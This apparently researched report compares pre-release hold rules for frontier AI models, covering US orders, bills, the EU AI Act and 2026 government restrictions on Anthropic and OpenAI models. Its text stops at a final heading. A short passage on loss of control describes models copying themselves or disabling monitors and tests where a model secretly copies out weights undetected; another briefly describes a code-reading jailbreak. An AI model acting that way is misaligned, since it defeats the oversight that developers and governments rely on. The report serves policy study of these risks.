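# Notice-and-Hold Periods Before the Release of Frontier AI Models

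## What a notice-and-hold period is

A notice-and-hold period requires the developer of a new frontier model, one of the most capable AI models, to tell the government that it is ready (the notice) and then wait a fixed time before releasing it (the hold). Government specialists use that time to test whether the model could help someone do serious harm. American law already imposes such waits on companies before large mergers and on drug makers before the first human trial of a new drug. For AI, the idea is still mostly a proposal. As of early December 2026, no United States statute imposes a hold on AI models, although an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to hand models over voluntarily for up to 30 days, and several bills in Congress would go further.

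A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and offer it as an online service, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

### Why the wait comes before release

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, because an order to the developer does not affect copies on other people's machines. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) describes open-weight models as ones that others can download and modify, unlike the closed systems of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Safeguards may also fail after fine-tuning, the further training that anyone with the weights can carry out. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing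 body, reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data as a precaution. The filtering worked, but it would not necessarily hold up against fine-tuning.

A model offered as an online service is easier to withdraw after release. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led to the worldwide suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5, which lasted nineteen days according to *Five questions the US government should answer* in Tech Policy Press. But if an attacker has already used a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, the attacker will still know about the flaw after the model is switched off. Withdrawal also cuts off every honest customer at once.

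The general case for holding models before release predates these events. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and capabilities are hard to stop from spreading. The first is a reason to test the finished model instead of relying on the developer's plans for it, and the other two are reasons to test it before public release.

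A hold can also give defenders time to prepare. An article in Lawfare describes a scenario in which a laboratory releases a model with notable hacking skills days before the November elections. Losing candidates could then blame the model for tampering, and officials would find the claim hard to dismiss. The article proposes a voluntary test two or three weeks before general release. Defenders benefit from a hold only if some of them can use the model during it to find and fix their own weaknesses, so several schemes give early access to *trusted partners*, selected organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure.

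The argument for a hold is strongest for models with published weights, but the White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme, Nextgov reported in August 2026. A national hold would also probably have little effect on foreign developers who publish weights abroad, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do in China.

### Who tests, and for what

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the older name is still more familiar. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations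 of national security risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also runs a taskforce that drew on more than ten agencies as of May 2026, according to NIST.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, is responsible for classified testing. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a secret benchmark of hacking ability. The agency's interest extends beyond these models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models," Defense One reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

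Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after launch. It lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the funding of its US counterpart, CAISI, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, though other accounts give $15 million. The story also reported that CAISI had no permanent head and that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. A tester's funding affects whether it can finish its work within a hold, and its independence affects whether it should be trusted with the power to stop a release.

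Testers first check whether a model can help with cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes more than 80 automated tests of skills such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing malware, with difficulty levels up to that of a human expert. Automated tests are quick but often underestimate what a model can do, so specialists in hacking and in AI also test the model by hand. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models reached only apprentice level in 2023 but had begun to complete expert tasks by 2025.

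For biological and chemical weapons, the worry is that a model could give a malicious person the working knowledge of a trained scientist. Less is public about the tests for this risk, and AISI deliberately leaves the details out of its agenda.

Loss of control means a model acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight, for example by copying itself to other computers or disabling the systems that monitor it. AISI built 50 tasks on self-replication. In one, the model must secretly copy out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system detecting it. CAISI's remit does not name this risk, and the NSA's benchmark concerns hacking. A hold on release is also less well suited to this risk, because a model may escape its developer's control during internal use, before the developer gives any notice.

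### The parts of the rule, in order

A *covered model* is one that the rule applies to. Some rules set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which a developer can calculate in advance but which tracks danger only roughly. Others set a threshold for capability, which tracks danger more closely but requires testing the model to find out whether the rule applies. In a third approach, an official designates the model. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA makes this choice with a benchmark that developers "can't see or contest".

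*Notice* is the filing, or the grant of access, that starts the hold period. Its contents matter because a tester who has the weights and can study the model with its safeguards off learns more than one who can only send requests to an online version. A careful rule starts the hold period only when the notice is complete. It also specifies what happens if the developer keeps training the model afterwards, since otherwise the released version may differ from the one the government examined.

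The *clock* counts calendar days or working days toward a particular event. Thirty working days take six weeks, compared with a little over four for thirty calendar days. Under the June order, the event is the planned release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release.

The tester may need more time than the hold allows. An *extension* adds days on grounds specified in the rule. *Tolling* pauses the clock, typically until the developer answers a request for information. This helps keep a developer from running down the clock by answering slowly, but it also lets a tester gain time by asking questions, so some rules limit the number of requests. If the tester finishes before the hold ends, *early termination* lets the developer release the model immediately.

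The hold ends when the government makes a decision, or lapses when the last day passes without one. A decision may clear the model or lead to a *prohibition*, an order or judgment that bars release with no fixed end date. If the hold lapses, the developer may release the model under a *default-proceed* rule but must keep waiting for approval under a *default-block* rule.

The last element is appeal, and the kind a developer needs depends on what happens by default if the tester hasn't decided when the period ends. If the tester prohibits a release, the developer can challenge its reasons. Under a default-block rule, a release may be blocked without any reasons to challenge, so the developer needs a way to make the tester decide.

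### One model under two default rules

Suppose a fictional company, Calder, finishes a model called Heron under a rule with a hold of 30 calendar days. Calder files a complete notice on Monday 1 February 2027. Day 1 is 2 February and day 30 is Wednesday 3 March.

The tester finishes the automated tests in the first week. On 15 February, day 14, specialists working by hand get Heron to break into a simulated company network. They had to guide it, and they want to know whether an unskilled attacker could get the same result. On 22 February they ask Calder for a version with its safeguards off, which arrives on 1 March. On 3 March the tester still needs two more weeks.

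Under the default-proceed rule, Calder may release Heron on Thursday 4 March. To prevent that, the tester has to seek a prohibition by 3 March, on evidence it knows to be incomplete. Suppose it does not, and finishes testing on 17 March, finding that a novice could use Heron to break into real networks. If Heron is an online service, the public has had it for 13 days, but Calder can still tighten the safeguards or take it down. If Calder published the weights on 4 March, the finding is useful mainly as a warning to defenders.

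Under the default-block rule, Calder cannot release its model on 4 March. The tester finishes on 17 March, Calder repairs the safeguards, and approval comes on 24 March, three weeks after the hold was due to end. But the rule set no binding deadline for the tester, which had four other models in its queue and might have finished in May. Calder's rivals would have sold their own models in the meantime.

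If the 17 March result is reassuring instead, the default-proceed rule gives the public a harmless model two weeks sooner, and the delay under the default-block rule has no benefit. On 3 March neither the tester nor Calder knows what the result will be, so the default rule determines who bears the consequences of that uncertainty.

Smaller clauses can matter as much as the default. If the rule had paused the clock while Calder prepared the other version, the hold would have lasted seven days longer, until 10 March, but the tester didn't finish until 17 March. A single 15-day extension would instead have kept the hold in place until 18 March.

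### Four arrangements that people confuse

Public debate often uses "pre-release testing" for arrangements with very different force.

| Arrangement | Must the developer wait? | Can the government stop release? | If the tester has not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | No | No | The developer releases when it likes |
| Wait with no power to stop | Yes, a fixed time | No | Release when the time is up |
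| Wait with a power to stop | Yes, a fixed time | Yes, by an order | Release when the time is up, unless an order or extension intervenes |
| Licence | Yes, until approval | Yes, by withholding approval | No release |

The agreements that several large companies made with the US government in May 2026 gave it only access to their models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials "are not blocking releases", though it expected the reviews to influence how and when new models came out. This kind of access depends on the goodwill of everyone involved. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's institute before release, then dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

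The Secure AI Act, a bill by Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that developers would not need approval to release the model and would not have to fix problems found in testing. The bill also has no provision for testing that takes longer than 21 days. The wait can still help, because it warns defenders and a developer who learns of a serious flaw has its own reasons to fix it. But if the developer disagrees with the tester or doesn't care, the wait only delays the release.

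The Heron example under the default-proceed rule combines a wait with a power to stop. The developer doesn't need permission to release, but the government can order a stop during the hold and has to justify the order. A law can also provide one without the other. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, notes that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model by emergency order, even during development, but would not require anyone to decide before release whether to block it.

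Under a licence, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it. A hold with a default-block rule is in effect a licence, however many days the hold is set to last. Sexton argues for mandatory vetting this strict, in which a model that fails cannot be released, and compares it with the vetting of cars, medicines and nuclear technology. In the memo, Sexton acknowledges two problems. Developers ship new models every few months while drug regulators can take years, and a White House with the power to approve models could use it for reasons other than safety. Sexton would therefore put time limits on decisions to block and make them as reversible as possible.

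The June order states that it creates no mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. But that summer, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners at the government's request and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, considered this government approval in practice, though not in law.

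## What the executive order and the 2026 bills say

The June executive order is the main federal text on pre-release testing now in force, and developers do not have to follow it. The other American texts are bills, discussion drafts and a think-tank memo. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The wording of these texts is good evidence of what lawmakers want from a hold but poor evidence of how one would run, because drafters leave much to later regulations and a gap in a clause may go unnoticed until a tester misses a deadline.

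### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its third section gives the lead on pre-release testing to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. The agencies had 60 days to set up the secret hacking benchmark, choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers. Because the benchmark measures only hacking ability, the scheme would not cover a model that is poor at breaking into computers but could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

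Under the framework, a developer may ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer may give the government access for "up to 30 days" before the planned release to trusted partners. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that gives the NSA access ten days before that release complies as fully as one that gives it 30 days before.

The period is also counted back from a date the developer picks. If Calder, the fictional company from the earlier example, plans to send Heron to its partners on 3 March, the government's window opens on 1 February at the earliest. If Calder moves the date to 10 March, the window moves with it. Because the window closes when the partners receive the model, the public may wait longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out.

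The drafters seem to have expected most of the defensive work to happen during the partner stage. Another section of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws and distribute the patches. None of this work can fully begin until the partners have the model. Yet the order doesn't specify how long the partner stage must last, so a developer could move from partners to the public in a day.

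The order also lacks several other parts of a hold. It does not specify the form of access, so a developer could provide the model's weights or only an account on its online service. The Federal Register text has no provision for an extension or for stopping the clock. The agencies must share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", with no deadline. If testing is unfinished on the planned release date, the developer can still release the model. That amounts to a default-proceed rule, but only because the order never required the developer to wait.

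The order's ban on creating a licensing requirement begins "Nothing in this section", so it covers only the testing section. A later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Those powers include export control, so the directive that led to the suspension of Fable 5 that month did not conflict with the order's wording. Another clause rules out any right enforceable in court against the government. A developer therefore cannot sue under the order to hold the NSA to 30 days, nor can a hospital that thinks the NSA rushed its review.

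The Next Web reported that companies can decline to take part without penalty, which is correct on paper. Fenwick points out, however, that the federal government is a large customer of many of these companies, so they might hesitate to refuse.

According to the law firm Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), the drafters cut the window from 90 days in an earlier version to 30. Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed the signing, telling reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) links the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Accounts differ on whether the 90 days would have been compulsory. The Miami Herald reported that the administration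 had considered mandatory reviews and then dropped the idea.

The 60 days ended on 1 August, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives as the date for the definition of a covered model. The government has not published the framework it drew up, and little is known publicly about it beyond its exclusion of open-weight models. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies filled the order's gaps, for example by agreeing with developers on what happens when a test overruns.

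The administration has kept adding to the scheme by other means. By early December its task force on superintelligence, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Leading companies had proposed an industry body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers, and King & Spalding cites reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had discussed the proposal with them.

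### Bills that set a clock without a power to stop

Senator Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061; U.S. Senate, 2026), would make the voluntary window mandatory. It sets no threshold for computing power and covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A model that seems harmless would therefore be covered if someone could fine-tune it into a dangerous one, and the developer would have to determine this before release.

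A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would devise the tests that determine which models meet this definition. Officials from NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would choose some of its members. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers, and the Board would decide by majority vote. The bill requires the Board to hold its first meeting within 120 days but sets no deadline for its first tests. That section doesn't set a later start date for the developers' duty, so the duty could apply before there is a settled way to tell which models it covers.

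The 21-day duty requires a provider to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center a frontier model's weights, configuration files and the software needed to run it before introducing the model into interstate or foreign commerce. This is much more than the June order specifies. With the weights on its own machines, the NSA could try to strip out the safeguards without asking the developer for a special version, and could keep testing after the model went on sale.

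The bill does not define "introduces into commerce". A general launch plainly qualifies, a preview for ten selected customers might, and use inside the developer's company probably doesn't. The term's meaning determines when the 21 days begin, because a developer that sends an early version to partners may already have introduced it. The bill also has no rule on which changes, made after the developer hands over the model, create a new model that needs its own 21 days.

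The bill also sets no deadline for the voluntary guidance that the NSA must produce from its tests, so the guidance could arrive after launch. The NIST director would decide whether a developer had skipped the access period, and the Attorney General could then seek a daily fine. A developer could contest having to enter its model in a new NIST registry, but the duty to provide access is separate from registration. King & Spalding found no procedure for disputing test results.

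Even so, in one respect the bill makes better use of the waiting time than the order does. The NSA would have to run a secure *test-bed*, a closed computing environment where operators of critical infrastructure, and the firms that write their software, could try a new model against their own systems before its release. A water company could learn that the model finds a security flaw in its control software and start repairing it during the 21 days. One practical weakness is that the bill directs the NSA to draw on computing resources provided under a 2023 executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

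Other members of Congress have also proposed access clocks. The AI Risk Management and Security Act would set a 45-day clock, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked the bill on 29 September 2026. In the House, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler have proposed the American AI Security Act.

The Heron example shows the difference between 21 and 45 days. If Calder hands over the weights on 1 February, Warner's bill lets it release Heron on 22 February, the day the testers in the example ask for a version without safeguards. Holding the weights might save them the week Calder took to supply that version, but they would still probably discover after the launch that a novice could break into real networks. A 45-day period would end on 18 March, one day after the testers finish on the original timetable. But if the rule only requires a wait, the finding would serve only as a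 warning, and Calder could read it on 17 March and release the model unchanged the next day.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Other proposals would let an official or a judge stop a model. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan developed together. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill reached the House on 23 July and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it.

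The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to frontier models, which it defines as those whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Duties increase with the size of the developer. The top tier covers companies that, over the past 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

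The regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise those thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power, some dangerous models would fall below the thresholds, and Congress would have to amend the Act to cover them again. The Act also requires the regulator to allow for efficiency gains when setting the thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with a power only to raise them.

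Under the Act, the largest developers would be routinely checked by *independent verification organisations*, private assessors licensed by the government. They would examine a company's safety framework, governance, and monitoring and reduction of risk. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A very useful model could therefore pass with a level of danger that would disqualify a less useful one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, described an emerging consensus on rules that make developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. This part of the Act follows that approach and involves no waiting period.

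A separate section covers the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) ties those orders to an "imminent catastrophic risk", so the scope of the power depends on a series of linked definitions.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The Act excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form,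 and it does not count a fall in share prices as damage to property.

The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is already a matter of likelihood, a model that can give a novice real help with a weapon arguably presents that risk from the day it is finished. On this reading, the Secretary could act on a test result without waiting for signs that anyone planned an attack. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant "imminent" to limit the Secretary's power, and that an emergency power should be used only in an emergency. The definition supports the broader reading, although the developer's is closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

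To issue an order on Heron, the Secretary would have to link the testers' finding to a single incident costing more than $1 billion or hurting more than 50 people. An attack on a hospital group might qualify, but a series of small thefts, each under the limit, would not, even if they totaled many billions of dollars. The Secretary would also have to show that Heron's help was not publicly available, which would be difficult if rival models of similar skill were already on sale. If Calder had trained Heron with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Heron would not be a frontier model and none of this would apply.

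The July text handles some practical questions better than Warner's bill. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but excludes sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it. A preview for outside testers would therefore not count as a release. The text also calls for a new risk assessment for some later changes, such as publishing the weights of a model previously available only online. This matters for any hold because a developer could otherwise clear a model as an online service and publish its weights the following week.

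Trahan's revised version, the FRONTIER Act, came out shortly before Congress's final month. Obernolte is not formally on the new bill, though Trahan says their talks continue. In the Transformer newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared it with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They judged the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive because it has no binding federal safety standards.

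### Licences and resident inspectors

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a full licensing system for advanced models. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

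Hashim and colleagues' comparison gives no time limit for approval under the MONITOR Act, though that is the clause that matters most to a developer who needs a licence. A limit would help the developer only if missing it had a consequence, such as automatic approval or a right to ask a court for a decision.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon after. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before what Hashim and colleagues call "internal or external deployment". Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

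Testing before internal use comes earlier than the checkpoint in any other American proposal described here, so an examiner could assess a model before it could escape control during that use. The drawback is that the government could delay a company's use of its own tools, including those it uses for research. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the agency could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

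On-site evaluators might also shorten the wait before release. They would have studied a model for months by the time the developer was ready to release it, and could already have a tentative view. However, they need security clearances, desks and salaries, and CAISI's budget is small.

The Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the draft's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model but would lack the inspectors and standards to evaluate it, so the Secretary would have to rely on voluntary testing, the developer's own reports, or evidence of harm after release. Hashim and colleagues call the 18 months the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is progressing. But writing the standards faster would leave developers little time to prepare and regulators little time to learn which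 tests work.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, says the emergency power targets models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and that developers would receive due process. The quoted phrase sounds stricter than the FRONTIER Act's wording, but a press release doesn't set the legal standard. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, so these details may change.

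None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A state could therefore set its own hold, and a developer might face both a federal decision and a state hold on the same model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, such as California's and New York's.

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a discussion draft that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, but the two proposals differ greatly in who decides and who has to go to court.

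*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the procedure and objects to most of it. The Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. The evaluators could also certify themselves, without a licence, and Hashim quotes a lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who warns that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit.

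There is still a reasonable case for using a judge, because a judge independent of the administration is a check on the political misuse that worried Sexton. Anthropic had direct experience of an abrupt federal order, and Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch". The instruction to weigh the harm of blocking a release but not the harm of allowing it is harder to defend, and the court would be just as independent without it.

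This route would also take time, because the Department would have to prepare a petition and the judge would have to read technical evidence that may be secret. If the developer is free to release the model in the meantime, it could publish the weights before the judge rules, and the ruling would come too late to matter. A court procedure therefore needs either a hold or a very quick temporary order.

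Hashim also argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim considered the draft's provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

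The proposals differ in who must act first. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to sue to stop a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary issues an order, and a developer who objects has to respond after it is in force. Under the MONITOR Act and the vetting proposed in Sexton's memo for Third Way, the developer has to win approval before release. Delay hurts the party that must act first, so this choice may affect how often models are stopped as much as the 50-person threshold does.

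The table compares the American texts on the points where they differ most. Warner's bill sets a fixed waiting period but gives no one the power to stop a release. The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft do give someone that power, but their main provisions set no fixed waiting period.

| Text | Who examines the model | Fixed wait | If no decision comes | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
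| Order 14409 (in force) | NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release to partners, voluntary | The developer may release | Nobody under the order; other laws still apply |
| Secure AI Act, S.5061 | NSA, which receives the weights | 21 calendar days | The developer may release | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private assessors, who review the developer's practices | None | The developer may release | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
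| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Until approval | No release | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Testing before internal or external use | Depends on how the standards apply | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators, who certify themselves | None | The developer may release | A federal judge, on the Commerce Department's petition |

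The order and Warner's bill are the two texts that set a number of days, and neither has a provision for extending the period, pausing it or ending it early. This matters little under the order, because a willing developer can agree to more or less time. Under Warner's bill, the 21 days are a legal minimum. A developer whose model the NSA cleared on day 3 would still have to wait the other 18 days, and the NSA would have no right to a 22nd day if it needed one.

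### The European Union's alternative

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report certain models and lets the European Commission restrict them, but it sets no hold period before release. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes such risk above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, though the company can argue that its model is an exception. Notification can come before the training run ends, and the company may launch without waiting for a reply. The Commission can then evaluate the model and request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines for refusal. These powers have applied since August 2026, but they have no effect on copies of weights that a company has already published.

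## Holds that governments have placed on AI models

While Congress was drafting these bills, the Trump administration was restricting models. In June 2026 it used export-control law against two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to keep a new model from the general public. These cases are a poor test of a statutory hold because they are few, officials improvised each one, and most of the detail comes from press reports or the companies themselves.

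### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. One, Fable 5, was already on the market and, by the company's account, available to hundreds of millions of people. The other, Mythos 5, was a related model and Anthropic's strongest for cybersecurity. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no similar earlier use of US export controls.

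Export controls usually stop a company from sending a sensitive product abroad without a licence. American rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a *deemed export*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone late that Friday (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), probably because an online service rarely knows its customers' nationalities. Its other models stayed available.

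The Department's letter cited national security but gave no specifics. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials seemed to have learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company had heard about it only orally. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic watched a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

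That is one side's account. A jailbreak that produces only easy findings in a demonstration might produce harder ones for a skilled, persistent attacker, and how much harder depends on the underlying model. Anthropic argued in reply that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that a standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases across the industry. The dispute was about how much risk is too much, and no existing rule settled it.

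A pre-release hold might not have prevented the episode. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills, though the company expected someone eventually would. People keep finding jailbreaks for as long as a model is in use, so a government that relies on a hold still needs some power to act after release.

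Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the model with the stronger hacking skills, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) noted that Commerce's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a public notice reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), Anthropic gave no reason for the change and promised to start restoring access the next day.

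The restriction lasted 18 days from directive to withdrawal, or 19 days if counted to when Anthropic planned to start restoring the models. The chosen defenders had permission after 14 days. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the directive set an end date, a test that the models could pass, or a deadline for the Department to reconsider. The company said it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

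### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On the same Friday that Commerce partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by one called Sol, but did not release it to the public. OpenAI said in its launch post that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners and had told officials who they were. It hoped to release the models generally "in the coming weeks". The government issued no directive and imposed no licence requirement.

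Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff more bluntly that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information relayed by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Waiting for officials to approve each partner is closer to a licence than to a courtesy notice of their names. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) also treated the arrangement as government approval, presenting both companies' announcements as part of an unprecedented government vetting of AI products for cybersecurity risks.

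Quartz (2026) reported that the public got GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement, once the administration had approved a broad release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*, which cites Axios, the Commerce Department gave its approval after CAISI had run more tests. OpenAI publicly criticised the hold, saying it kept the best tools from developers and companies.

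Of the American cases, this one came closest to a designed hold, because CAISI had testing to do and the release followed when it finished. But no one had said publicly what result would count as a pass or when CAISI had to finish. The 13 days understate the length of the review, since officials had seen the models' capabilities before 26 June. The wait also doesn't fit the June executive order, whose window closes when the partners get the model, which is when OpenAI's wait began.

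OpenAI could legally have refused. But by 26 June, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks because of one letter, and any rival could see what the government might do to a company that released a model over its objections. This may have influenced OpenAI's decision, but that is a guess. OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, such as keeping its federal customers and getting a quick approval.

### Who picks the partners

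In both cases a few organisations had access to a model while everyone else waited. Until the summer, the developers chose those organisations. Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

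The choice of early-access partners matters more the longer a hold lasts. A bank on the list can repair its own software early, but it can also use a stronger model for ordinary business while its competitors cannot. Developers had often included their major corporate customers. Officials have no sales to protect, but they might favour political allies, and an excluded company would have trouble proving it. A published standard for choosing partners, based on what each one has to defend, would make either kind of favouritism easier to spot.

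### GPT-6 Astra and the waits that developers impose on themselves

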